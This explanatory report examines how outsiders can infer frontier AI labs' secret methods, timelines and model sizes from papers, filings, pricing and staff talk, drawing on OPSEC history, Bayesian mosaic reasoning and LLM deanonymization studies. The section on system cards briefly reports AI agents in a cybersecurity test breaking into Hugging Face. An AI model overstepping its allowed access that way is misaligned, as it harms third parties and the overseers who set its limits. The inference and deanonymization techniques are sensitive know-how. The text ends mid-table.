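# Protecting frontier AI lab secrets against inference from publications, job postings and staff talk

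## What are AI labs trying to keep secret, and from whom?

Frontier AI labs are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. They sell access to their systems, publish some research and talk a great deal about where the technology is heading. They mostly keep secret the methods that make their systems better than their competitors' and how far their unreleased work has got. Outsiders can sometimes work these out without breaking into anything, by reading papers, job adverts, power permits and company accounts, or by listening to staff. Each of these sources exists for a legitimate reason, so a lab cannot simply get rid of them.

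### How a frontier model is made

Building a frontier model takes computing power ("compute"), data, and algorithms, the procedures that turn the other two into a working system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the process in stages. Developers first collect and clean an enormous body of text, images and other material. In pre-training, they run this material through a neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights, and the training procedure adjusts them a little whenever the network makes a mistake. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

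Pre-training produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet fit for any particular job. In post-training, the developers refine it by training it further on chosen examples or by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones, and they test it between rounds until they are satisfied with the results. Then they combine the model with other software, such as a chat interface, and deploy it to customers or only to their own staff. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

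The finished weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers publish theirs as open-weight models. A lab that wants to keep its weights private knows which servers to guard. The know-how behind the weights is harder to guard because it is spread across source code, design documents, chat messages and employees' memories.

### Algorithmic insights

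*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), published by the American research organisation RAND, was the first systematic attempt to say what protecting this know-how would involve. It defines an algorithmic insight as a novel technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system's efficiency, performance, deployability or similar qualities. The definition covers both the idea and its practical implementation, but excludes chips, raw datasets and model weights. It also excludes textbook methods such as backpropagation (the standard way of calculating how to adjust the weights), unless a company has packaged them into something proprietary.

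They sort insights by where in a model's life they apply:

- **Pretraining and training-time insights.** An example is the 2022 "Chinchilla" finding that, for a given amount of compute, developers often did better to use more data and a smaller model. Methods of choosing data belong here too, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that they greatly affect what a system can do.
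- **Post-training insights.** In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer.
- **Inference and deployment optimization insights.** In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next stretch of text and the large model checks it, which speeds up the answer. ("Inference" here is the engineers' word for running a trained model. Everywhere else below it has its ordinary meaning of working something out.)

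According to RAND, how hard an insight is to protect depends on its size, who needs access to it, what medium holds it, and whether outsiders can observe it. Two more properties, transferability and shelf life, affect how much a rival would want it. The transformer, the network design underneath most of today's leading models, is a useful example for considering all six. Google researchers published it in 2017, so nobody had to steal it, but it suggests the difficulties a lab would face in protecting a comparable insight.

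Some technical ideas are small enough to remember, such as the transformer. Earlier language networks read a sentence one word at a time and carried a running summary forward. The transformer instead calculates how relevant every other word is to each word, and it does this for all the words together, which suits chips that perform many calculations in parallel. That is most of the idea, and the central formula fits on one line. A custom training pipeline, by contrast, may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which is too much for anyone to memorize and take out of the building.

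Access to a model's design would be wide, because many of the people who train, debug or run the model have to know it. Information about the design would exist in nearly every medium, including code, documents, slides for the leadership, people's memories and, to some extent, the weights, which can reveal the methods that produced them. Some secrets are easier for outsiders to observe than others. They may be able to infer part of a model's architecture from its benchmark scores, outputs and response times, but a subtle training trick may leave no trace at all. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, were much easier to observe, since anyone who used one could see roughly what was new about it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged in CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025 that this innovation had come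 first from OpenAI. Anthropic had by then developed versions too, within about six months.

The transformer proved transferable, working for translation, images and speech as well as text. Its shelf life has been unusually long, nearly a decade so far. RAND puts the shelf life of insights in general at weeks to years, depending on how soon someone else finds the same thing or something better.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an insight's value and its size. Participants in their workshop, which drew on twenty experts, thought that something like the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. This is expert opinion, not a count of real cases, though the reasoning is hard to fault. Amodei made the same point at the Council on Foreign Relations when he spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code".

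Even a small secret can be protected. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that probably only dozens of people at a lab need the key implementation details of a given breakthrough, even if many more know the basic idea. Aschenbrenner also compared labs to quantitative trading firms, which, according to people in the business, keep their secrets even though an employee could ruin the firm's edge in an hour's conversation with a competitor. The party scenario doesn't distinguish between hearing an idea and being able to make it work, which also requires chips, data and engineers.

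### Capability timelines

The other secret is a lab's capability timeline, meaning what its unreleased systems can do now and when it expects to reach further abilities. It contains no methods. Labs can use a new model internally, or with a few partners, well before they sell it to everyone, so their public products lag behind what they have built. In June 2026, for instance, Anthropic had not widely released its Mythos model but was using it with partners to find and close security holes, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic files for IPO*. In that case, outsiders at least knew the model existed.

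Executives voluntarily disclose parts of the timeline. At the CFR event, Amodei predicted models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields within two to four years, with 70 or 80 percent confidence. When a questioner asked what would happen if training data ran out, he replied, "without being too specific", that it would not be terribly difficult to extend the new reasoning methods to a much wider range of tasks. The audience learned something about the lab's expectations but almost nothing about its technique. It is unclear how much of the forecast to believe, since a chief executive has commercial reasons to sound optimistic and outsiders lack the internal test results behind it.

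Rivals want AI labs' secrets because knowing that something works helps a research team decide where to spend its effort. This evidence that a thing can be done, called an existence proof, helps even when the method stays hidden. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) starts from a related observation, that the cost of reproducing a capability tends to fall once somebody has demonstrated it at the frontier. Sytsma attributes the fall to better hardware, more efficient algorithms and the spread of knowledge, so existence proofs can explain only part of it.

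Investors have a more direct interest. Anthropic applied in October 2026 to list its shares on Nasdaq. In his commentary on the filing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or getting AI to improve AI. He also reads the company as claiming that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. If that reading is right, the date when a lab's models can do research by themselves is among the most price-sensitive facts it holds.

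Governments want to know what dangerous things a model could help someone do. Amodei urged the US government to keep testing models for biological and nuclear risks, and noted that it could run the same tests on foreign systems such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. But testing requires access to the model, so a government that wants to learn about an unreleased model in another country has to rely on espionage or inference. The public has the plainest reason to ask how close dangerous systems are, because it would bear the risks. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, in the same October filing, Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

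### Theft, leak and inference

Secrets can get out in ways that call for different defences. One is theft, which means taking protected material without permission. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. A jury convicted Ding of trade-secret theft and economic espionage in January 2026. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government, but upheld the theft verdict, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ding is appealing, according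 to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

A leak starts when someone who legitimately knows a secret reveals it, deliberately or carelessly. In 2024, Aschenbrenner described lab staff chattering at San Francisco parties, and articles and rumours that purported to give extensive details of various labs' algorithmic advances. He was arguing for much tighter security and named no particular secret, so his account is testimony about a culture more than a documented case. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that their experts consistently ranked human sources, including careless talk, as the highest-priority threat.

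Inference needs no such insider, because the observer obtains every piece of information legitimately and reasons from it to what the lab has not disclosed. On 1 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement for a share offering to the US securities regulator. Within days the investment site Augment published *Anthropic's S-1*, a reconstruction of the draft from public records. One piece, a reported contract for computing power with the AI company xAI, had appeared in a filing by SpaceX, whose disclosures Anthropic did not control. Augment also described trustees with no financial stake who would ultimately elect a majority of the board, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), public since 26 October, sets out that arrangement. The example concerns finances and governance, not training methods, and a company's finances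 leave far more public records than its research does.

A thief may leave traces in access logs and can be taken to court. A leaker has usually broken a promise to an employer. Someone who infers a secret by reading public filings carefully has usually done nothing wrong, and the lab may never find out. RAND's catalogue of 44 ways to acquire insights deals mostly with theft and leaks, and its framework covers inference chiefly through the property of observability.

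### Who is watching

Rival labs can do the most with a secret method because they already have the chips and engineers to try it. A credible hint about a competitor's approach can lead a lab to change its research direction, and a hint about the competitor's timeline can lead it to launch a product sooner.

Foreign states can pass what they learn to domestic companies, or use it to decide how much to spend on chips and data centres. They can also combine open information with capabilities that nobody else has. RAND describes a standard operation by a leading state-backed group as about a hundred specialists working for a year on a budget of up to $10 million, and estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than a hundred of these a year. Inference can also help such an adversary decide which teams or people are worth the expense of an operation.

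Analysts at research institutes and investment firms turn scattered facts into estimates and often publish them, so every other observer can use them. Journalists can ask people inside the company to confirm a guess, which analysts usually cannot do. Traders can profit from knowing slightly more than the market about a lab's spending or its next release, even though they have no use for the technique itself. They can act on that knowledge by trading shares in chip makers and power companies as well as the lab's own.

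A lab can borrow established practices to reveal less to these people. Operations security (OPSEC) is the practice of finding and reducing the indicators that an organisation's ordinary activity gives off. An indicator is any observable fact that makes one explanation of that activity more likely than another. Compartmentalization divides knowledge inside the organisation so that each person sees only what their job requires, and RAND builds its five security levels for insights around it. Publication review checks papers, posts, talks and job adverts for sensitive content before they go out.

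## How can public facts add up to a secret?

A single public fact rarely reveals much. A lab could have many innocent reasons to advertise for an engineer with an unusual speciality, for example. But facts that are harmless individually can reveal a secret when someone combines them, which is known as the mosaic effect. Its strength depends on a few simple quantities that are hard to estimate.

### The odds calculation

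Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1:9, one chance that a claim is true against nine that it is false. To work out how much a piece of evidence should count, divide the probability of seeing it if the claim is true by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The result is called the likelihood ratio. The odds after seeing the evidence (the posterior odds) then follow from the odds before (the prior odds):

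posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

With several independent pieces of evidence, multiply by each ratio in turn.

In an invented example, an analyst starts with a 10% estimate that a lab has found a new training method. The analyst then finds five indicators: a job advert for a rare speciality, a large order for an unusual kind of memory chip, a conference talk on a problem most people had given up on, a price cut that competitors can't explain, and a senior researcher's move to a new team. Each is three times as likely if the lab has the method as if it doesn't. (Perhaps 30% of labs with such a method would place that advert, and 10% of labs without it.) Any one indicator raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, or only 25%. All five together multiply the odds by 243, to 27:1, or about 96%.

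Some changes to the story make a big difference to this answer, and others make surprisingly little.

| What the analyst has | Multiply 1:9 by | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent indicators | 3⁵ = 243 | 27:1 | 96% |
| Five indicators that all trace back to one source | 3 | 1:3 | 25% |
| Four indicators, because the lab quietly suppressed one | 3⁴ = 81 | 9:1 | 90% |
| Four indicators and a silence four times likelier under the secret | 81 × 4 = 324 | 36:1 | 97% |

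Multiplying only works if the indicators are independent. Among labs that have the method, those that place the advert must be no more likely than the rest to cut their prices, and the same must hold among labs that don't have it. Five news stories that repeat one anonymous remark count as a single indicator, and an analyst who multiplies them as five will get 96% when the right answer is 25%. Most real collections of indicators fall somewhere between full independence and pure repetition. A lab judging its own exposure should therefore worry less about a rumour that ten websites have copied from each other than about an advert, a purchase and a price cut that come from unrelated departments.

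Removing one indicator out of five does little, because the other four still support the same conclusion. Each removal divides the odds by three, so the lab would have to remove three to bring the analyst's estimate back to 50%, and all five to bring it back to 10%. The lab also has to guess which other indicators the analyst has already found.

The result depends heavily on the analyst's starting estimate and on the ratio assigned to each indicator. An analyst who started at 1% instead of 10% would reach only 71% on the same five indicators. If the suspected secret made each indicator only 1.5 times as likely, instead of three times, an analyst who started at 10% would end at 46%. Nobody can measure these ratios for a secret training method, so a confident final figure may only reflect the analyst's confident guesses. A single strong indicator can be better evidence than several weak ones,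 as when the economist Armen Alchian inferred from one company's share price that hydrogen bombs used lithium.

### Silence as evidence

The last row of the table needs some care, because an advert and its plain absence can't both point to the secret. If the secret makes the advert more likely, it must make the absence less likely. But a conspicuous gap can point to the secret. Suppose the team has always advertised its openings and now advertises none. An observer who knows the team's habits may think this four times as likely if there is something to hide, which would make the silence stronger evidence than the advert would have been. Soviet physicists reasoned like this during the Second World War, when papers on nuclear fission stopped appearing in American journals.

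*Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, 2026) reproduced the problem on a small scale with language models. The researchers gave each of five frontier models a secret word, told it not to reveal the word, and asked it to write a story. A second model then tried to pick the secret from two options, where chance is 50%. The word never appeared in the stories, but the guesser scored as high as 79% because the secret had influenced the topic, imagery and setting. When told to hide the word more actively, some models steered their stories so far from it that the guesser did worse than chance. This also leaks the secret, because anyone who knew of the habit could reverse the guess.

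Short jokes revealed nothing about the secret, because the models tended to tell one of a few stock jokes whatever the secret was. A company can protect its secrets in a similar way, because silence carries no information if it is equally likely with and without a secret. A lab that never comments on its training methods can decline to comment on a new one without revealing anything. But it has to adopt this habit before it has something to hide, and then keep quiet about many things it could safely have discussed.

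### The Yale exercise

In 1951 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) paid a group at Yale University to write a mock Soviet estimate of American military strength, using only unclassified printed material. Sherman Kent, who worked in the CIA office that commissioned the estimate, describes the project in *The Yale Report*. William Dunham, a Yale historian, recruited 15 people from history and six other departments, including classics and chemistry. Most had no background in military intelligence. They spent 99 person-weeks on the estimate between late June and early September.

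Their 627-page report gave the locations of 251 army units, from an infantry division in Germany to a signals unit in Okinawa, and listed major warships by name and fleet. It also correctly identified the Navy's first air unit capable of delivering an atomic bomb, which the Navy had classified as secret.

After skimming the study's conclusions, Kent told the CIA's director at a reception that the study was probably about 90 percent correct. Within weeks, President Truman told reporters that newspapers and magazines had revealed 95 percent of the country's secret information. Neither number came from a systematic check. Truman was also wrong about the source, since most of the material came from official and semi-official releases. Senior officials had at some point cleared practically all of it.

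The atomic stockpile estimate is a better test because Kent later learned how accurate it was. A physicist in the group, who was not a weapons specialist, estimated that the United States had between 600 and 2,400 bombs, most likely about 1,500. About twenty years later, an official with access to the real number told Kent that the estimate was too high and that the error was avoidable. The physicist had missed two published clues. One was the power level of the reactors that made plutonium, which appeared in a Canadian government report on a Soviet spy ring. The other was in the US Atomic Energy Commission's reports to Congress. The official thought an analyst with both clues and more expertise could have worked out the stockpile almost exactly. The estimate therefore failed because the physicist lacked skill and time, which a hostile intelligence service could have supplied. The reactor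 clue was published only because a spy had stolen it, so not every public fact starts out as a legitimate disclosure.

A partial disclosure gives away the rest when the missing part is easy to work out. As Kent put it, "if you tell a man that 2+1+X=5", he can easily find X.

The CIA also commissioned a companion study of what the United States *intended* to do, but it was disappointing, and the agency filed it without circulating it. One failed study doesn't prove that intentions are harder to infer than forces, but the idea is plausible because a plan may exist only in a few people's heads, while army divisions leave records. An AI lab's capability timeline includes both existing systems and plans.

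Truman used the Yale findings to defend an executive order that tightened the protection of military information. Kent thought the order had little visible effect. The officials who had been releasing the material still had the authority and motives to do so, including pressure from Congress and rivalry between the armed services. He believed the Yale group could have written the same report with the order in force.

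### PURPLE DRAGON and the five steps of OPSEC

By the summer of 1966, American bombing in Vietnam was doing less damage than commanders had expected. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, discovered that enemy stations were broadcasting warnings of B-52 raids before the bombers arrived. The military set up a survey, codenamed PURPLE DRAGON, to find out how the enemy knew. According to the agency's internal history, *PURPLE DRAGON* (1993), the survey teams decided to "put ourselves in the position of the adversary" and follow each operation from planning to completion, looking closely at details that seemed too small to matter.

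One of the enemy's most likely sources was routine air traffic paperwork. Whenever a bomber was due to cross from one air traffic control zone to another, international rules required a flight plan and an altitude reservation. The control centre then published a notice to other aircraft giving the flight path and the times of entry and exit, and broadcast it to neighbouring centres. The enemy could therefore learn that a raid was coming without breaking a code.

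In December 1966, the survey's first month, the enemy stations gave warning of 34% of the B-52 raids, on average eight and a half hours ahead. By April 1967, after the military had adopted the survey's recommendations, they gave warning of 5%, on average less than half an hour ahead. This is unusually good evidence that closing a trace can work, but the figures cover only the two stations that the NSA had identified. According to the same history, the enemy also listened to unencrypted radio warnings meant to keep friendly forces clear of the bombs, and these gave ten to thirty minutes' notice of almost all B-52 raids. The fixes seem to have deprived the enemy of hours of preparation without restoring complete surprise.

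For a separate campaign of fighter-bomber raids on North Vietnam, the team considered changing how refuelling aircraft communicated. It dropped the idea because enemy radar could detect the approaching planes anyway, so the change would have complicated refuelling without reducing the enemy's warning time much.

The team coined the term OPSEC for its method. In January 1988 President Reagan ordered every federal department and agency with classified or sensitive national security activities to adopt it. *The National OPSEC Program* (1990), a monograph by the government's Interagency OPSEC Support Staff, sets out the five steps in Reagan's directive:

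1. **Identify critical information.** These are the few facts whose loss would seriously harm the activity.
2. **Analyse threats.** Work out who wants the information, what they need to know, and how well they can collect and interpret it.
3. **Analyse vulnerabilities.** Go through the activity in the order in which it happens, as an outsider would see it, and find the indicators that somebody could piece together.
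4. **Assess risks.** Match the vulnerabilities to the threats, and weigh the likely harm against the cost of preventing it.
5. **Apply countermeasures.** Change procedures, tighten security or mislead the adversary, then keep checking whether the measures work.

In practice the steps overlap, and an organisation may repeat some several times. The monograph says that the most accessible indicators usually arise in support work such as budgeting, logistics and maintenance, which traditional security programmes often overlook. It also says that protection will sometimes cost too much, and that the manager must then accept the loss or cancel the operation.

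The other steps are fairly useless without the second. According to the NSA, survey teams after Vietnam often studied war games that had no definite enemy. They recorded every lapse they saw without asking whether anybody could have exploited it or would have wanted the information.

### The mosaic theory in court

The US government also uses the mosaic effect as a legal argument. The Freedom of Information Act gives the public a right to request federal records, with exceptions for national security. Under the "mosaic theory", an agency can withhold an individually harmless document on the grounds that an adversary might combine it with others.

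David Pozen's *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005), published in the *Yale Law Journal*, accepts that the theory is essentially valid but argues that agencies had been applying it in ways that nobody could disprove and that invited abuse. Agencies had pressed the theory more aggressively since the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Pozen wanted judges to examine their claims more closely. *The Mosaic Theory* (2010), by the civil-liberties lawyer Jameel Jaffer, similarly treats the theory as uncontroversial as a description of the world but disputed when someone uses it to justify an action.

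The mosaic argument can come to cover everything, because almost any fact is slightly more likely if some secret or other is true. Only the agency knows which secret it has in mind and what the other pieces are, and it can decline to explain them by saying that doing so would complete the mosaic. Boing Boing (2013) reported that a researcher named Shapiro had sued the FBI for some 350,000 documents. The bureau replied that his many requests, taken together, formed a mosaic whose release could "significantly and irreparably damage national security". Shapiro also asked for records of how the FBI itself used the theory. In that dispute, a federal appeals court overturned a ruling for the bureau because the FBI had not properly explained its decisions, but the court did not reject the theory (Justia, *Shapiro v. Department of Justice*, 2019).

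The odds calculation suggests that a good mosaic claim would have to include a particular secret, an estimate of what the adversary already knows, and some idea of how much one more document would change the adversary's confidence. Withholding a fact matters most when the adversary is unsure. In the invented case, one more indicator raises an analyst's confidence from 25% to 50%, but it would add only six percentage points for an analyst already at 90%. Pozen's objection also applies to an AI lab that cites the mosaic effect as a reason not to publish, and outsiders have no freedom of information law they can use to challenge the lab.

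### Language models as analysts

Someone has to read all the relevant public facts to infer a secret from them, and until recently this took a lot of work. The Yale exercise took almost two person-years. Language models can now do much of the reading.

An early experiment showed that a model could combine scattered facts even when no single document stated the conclusion. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about how far a place called "City 50337" was from various known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away. None of the statements identified the city. Afterwards the model could identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about its country and food. In other tasks, models worked out the bias of a coin from individual flips, or a mathematical function from examples of its output. The results were unreliable,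 and the model couldn't work out some functions at all. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the researchers compared them. Both models are long out of date, but the main lesson for secrecy still holds. A model can infer a fact even after every explicit statement of it has been deleted, if enough of its consequences remain.

More recently, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether an AI agent could identify the people behind pseudonymous accounts by searching the open web. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their real names on LinkedIn. They removed the names and other direct identifiers, then gave the agent a summary of each person's posts. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and abstained on nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. In a harder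 test, the agent tried to identify 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews about their work. The researchers judged nine of its answers right and two wrong, though they could not fully verify them.

Another of their experiments comes close to measuring the mosaic effect itself. The researchers split the posts of 9,781 Reddit users into two sets, one from a large film forum and one from smaller ones, and had a system match each user's two sets using only opinions about films. When set so that 90% of its matches were correct, the system found 3.1% of the users who had mentioned just one film in both sets, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

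A larger pool of candidates protected people less than one might hope. The team searched for the Hacker News accounts that belonged to particular LinkedIn profiles, again with 90% of matches correct. It found 68% of them among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. In Bayesian terms, the larger pool made the prior odds about 89 times worse, but the details in people's posts compensated for most of that.

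Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these success rates are probably too high for people who are really trying to hide. Someone who links a forum account to their real name has little reason to be careful on it. The researchers add that the models use the same clues a skilled investigator would, but at a lower cost. A lab employee's pseudonymous post may therefore now be traceable by people who would never have paid for an investigator.

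There is less evidence about inferring organisations' secrets. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies of AI for intelligence work and related investigations. More than twenty raised concerns about hallucination, a model's tendency to state false or invented things. Only one had measured how often it happened in a complete system for analysing public information, and it found a rate of 4% under favourable conditions that other researchers cannot reproduce. There was no shared benchmark, and nobody had tested the autonomous systems against an opponent trying to fool them. Too little has been measured to conclude that current agents are bad at the job.

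*Reading Is Not Leaking* (Al Ameen, 2026) examines a problem closer to the one a lab faces. Al Ameen invented sixteen companies, gave each of them private facts and a public record, and wrote 128 questions that a competitor or investor might ask about finances, suppliers, hiring and pending deals. Six automated readers, four of them language models, then tried to answer from the public record. For 56 of the questions, no reader ever gave a correct answer. The correct answers to the other questions were less impressive than they looked, because always giving the most common answer to each question would have earned most of every reader's score.

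He separates the parts of such a score with a simple formula:

accuracy = leakage rate × reading accuracy + lucky guesses

The leakage rate is the share of questions that can be answered from the public record, and reading accuracy is the share of those that the reader gets right. Suppose 30% of the questions can be answered from the record and a reader gets two-thirds of these right, which adds 20 percentage points to its score. If the reader also guesses correctly on another 20% of the questions, its total score is 40%, half of it from lucky guesses. A lab that saw only the total would overestimate how much its public record had given away.

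Even when the language models supported an answer with a quotation from the record, they were right in only 49% to 73% of the cases that the scoring could settle. Al Ameen's system, which derives each answer from marked passages by explicit rules, was right in 93% of the cases where it certified an answer. But he built it while reading about these same invented companies many times, which gave it an advantage it would not have with a real company.

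He also tested a defence in which the company replaced a revealing statement with a true but vaguer one, such as a range instead of an exact number. None of the four language models could then infer any fact that depended on a single statement. By his measure, this took 40% less editing than deleting the statements, and it avoids leaving a conspicuous gap. The result covers only facts that a single statement gave away, which are the easiest to protect. When several independent traces point to the same secret, blurring one of them leaves the company in roughly the same position as the invented lab after it suppressed one indicator out of five.

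## What do papers, products and accidental releases reveal?

A lab decides what to publish but has less control over what readers can infer. Its papers have to convince other scientists, and its safety documents have to satisfy regulators. Rivals can read both and can usually buy access to the lab's products.

### Research papers

A normal scientific paper reveals a lot, because researchers are supposed to describe a method well enough for others to repeat it. Ablations, in which researchers remove one component of a system at a time and measure how much worse it gets, are often especially useful to a competitor. If a paper combines ten tricks and only two make much difference, a competitor can learn which two from the ablations instead of running the experiments itself.

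Other parts of a paper contain smaller clues. The citations point to earlier work that the team took seriously, the author list shows who is working with whom, and the acknowledgements may name a hardware supplier. A group that suddenly stops writing about a subject may have found something valuable, as Soviet physicists suspected when American papers on fission stopped appearing. The group may also have given up on the subject or lost its lead author.

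OpenAI broke with scientific custom in its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4. Citing competition and safety, it withheld the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power used, and how it had built the dataset and trained the model. It described the method only in outline, as a transformer trained to predict text and then refined with human feedback. But OpenAI also disclosed that it had accurately forecast how well GPT-4 would predict text, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Rivals learned from this that small experiments could forecast the result of a huge training run. The report also revealed part of OpenAI's internal organisation, because it grouped contributors by tasks as specific as "training run babysitting".

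### System cards and legal forms

Labs now publish a system card with most major models, mainly to describe the model's risks and the tests they ran. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers safety at great length but has only two short paragraphs on how OpenAI made the model. They say that OpenAI trained Astra on filtered "diverse datasets" and used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason before answering. They don't mention size, architecture or computing power. The equivalent passage in the card for an earlier model, GPT-5.6, was more specific about data sources, listing the public internet, outside partners, and the company's users, trainers and researchers.

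The safety material reveals more about timing. OpenAI writes that it tightened its controls on training and testing after "the Hugging Face incident", and soon afterwards determined that Astra might reach the Critical level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework. In that incident, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The independent evaluator METR investigated it in August. A reader can therefore date OpenAI's internal judgement to the few weeks before it released Astra on 3 September.

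A model card can also reveal how well a lab is defended, which would be useful to anyone planning a theft. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) notes that Google's card for Gemini 2.5 described it as aligned with the second of RAND's five security levels for model weights.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a standard form about their training data, and OpenAI's form includes facts that it left out of its card. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that Astra is not a modified version of an earlier model, which outsiders might otherwise have spent weeks trying to establish. OpenAI used text generated by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and other models, and paid experienced professionals to create examples of real office work. Its web crawl ended in about May 2026, but the latest date it gives for any training data is 6 August, four weeks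 before release. OpenAI may have fixed most of its pre-training data by late spring and kept collecting examples for post-training, but it hasn't confirmed this, and the dates would fit other explanations.

The form asks for the amount of data in broad ranges. OpenAI ticked "more than 10 trillion tokens" of text, where a token is a word or part of a word. This is the highest range, so labs that used 11 trillion and 100 trillion tokens would tick the same box. The regulator has in effect adopted the defence that worked in Al Ameen's experiment, which was to make a true but vaguer statement.

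### Estimating a model's size

A model's size is its number of weights, or parameters. Anyone can count them in an open-weight model, but the developers of most leading closed models keep the number private. As Nikolić points out in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026), an outsider who doesn't know a model's size can't tell whether it is better because of a new algorithm, better data or scale. A good estimate of size would therefore help a rival judge whether there is an algorithmic insight to look for.

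Outsiders can estimate a model's size from its price and speed. Chips read the model's weights from memory to produce each token, so a larger model is generally slower and more expensive to run. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, used this to estimate the size of OpenAI's GPT-4o for the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI was serving GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second for $10 per million output tokens. The older GPT-4 Turbo ran at about 55 tokens a second at most and cost $30 per million. Erdil modelled how fast and cheaply a particular chip, rented at an assumed $3 an hour, could run scaled-down copies of the original GPT-4. Allowing for an unknown profit margin, a copy about an eighth of the original's size best matched GPT-4o's price and speed.

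Erdil assumed that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, estimated from this that GPT-4o had about 200 billion, and warned that the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. But OpenAI had never published the 1.8 trillion figure, and any error in it would make the GPT-4o estimate wrong in the same proportion.

Prices also change for reasons unrelated to model size. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance on standard tests was falling by a factor of five to ten a year. When it looked only at open models, to control for competition, and adjusted for cheaper hardware, it attributed a factor of about three a year to better algorithms. A price cut on its own is therefore weak evidence of a new method. A high price is also ambiguous, because a lab can charge more per token if its model needs fewer tokens to solve a problem, whatever the model's size.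 The analysis firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Anthropic's Mythos might cost five times as much per token as its Opus model, but that it needed fewer tokens to solve the same problem.

A second method tests what a model knows. Better training can squeeze more reasoning ability into a small model, but the founding year of an obscure university has to be stored somewhere. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Li wrote 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity and put them to 93 open models of known size. The results followed a simple rule:

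score = 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters) + a constant

Each tenfold increase in a model's size adds about 16 percentage points to its score. Li uses this relationship to estimate a closed model's size from its score. A difference of only 10 points changes the estimate by a factor of more than four, so small faults in the test can cause very large errors.

The first version of Li's paper on incompressible knowledge probes estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis in *Sanity-checking “Incompressible Knowledge Probes”* (2026) and found two main problems. Wrong answers were supposed to lose marks, but Li's code raised every negative tier score to zero, contrary to the paper's description. This inflated the scores of small models, which guess more, and so distorted the rule for estimating size from scores. About 9% of the questions were also ambiguous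 or had a wrong answer in the key. For example, one question asked which country Cape Simpson is in, and the key gave "Greenland", although Alaska and Antarctica also have Cape Simpsons.

With both problems corrected, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence took the drop as a sign that the method was fragile and did not treat the new figure as the model's true size. In Li's revised version, which uses simpler scoring and has 89 questions removed, the estimate is 4.7 trillion, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

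The revised method can still mislead. Its estimates imply that Anthropic's Opus models shrank from about 1.3 trillion parameters in version 4.6 to 236 billion in version 4.8. Li attributes the apparent drop to the newer versions declining to answer, which lowers their scores even when they could have answered correctly. However, the method passes one small check. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) discloses that the Pro version is the same underlying model with more computing power per answer, and Li's estimates for the two differ by only about 13%.

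Nikolić estimated model size using famous texts instead of obscure facts. Nearly every model has seen *Alice in Wonderland* during training, and larger ones predict its next word better. The method works well for models that use all their weights for every token. Many leading models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights at a time, and for these Nikolić claims only a minimum size. In tests on 16 open models of this type, every minimum was correct, but some were far below the true size. A trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Xiaomi got a minimum of 111 billion.

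The methods disagree widely about the same models:

| Model | Price and speed | Famous texts | Obscure facts, first version | Obscure facts, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
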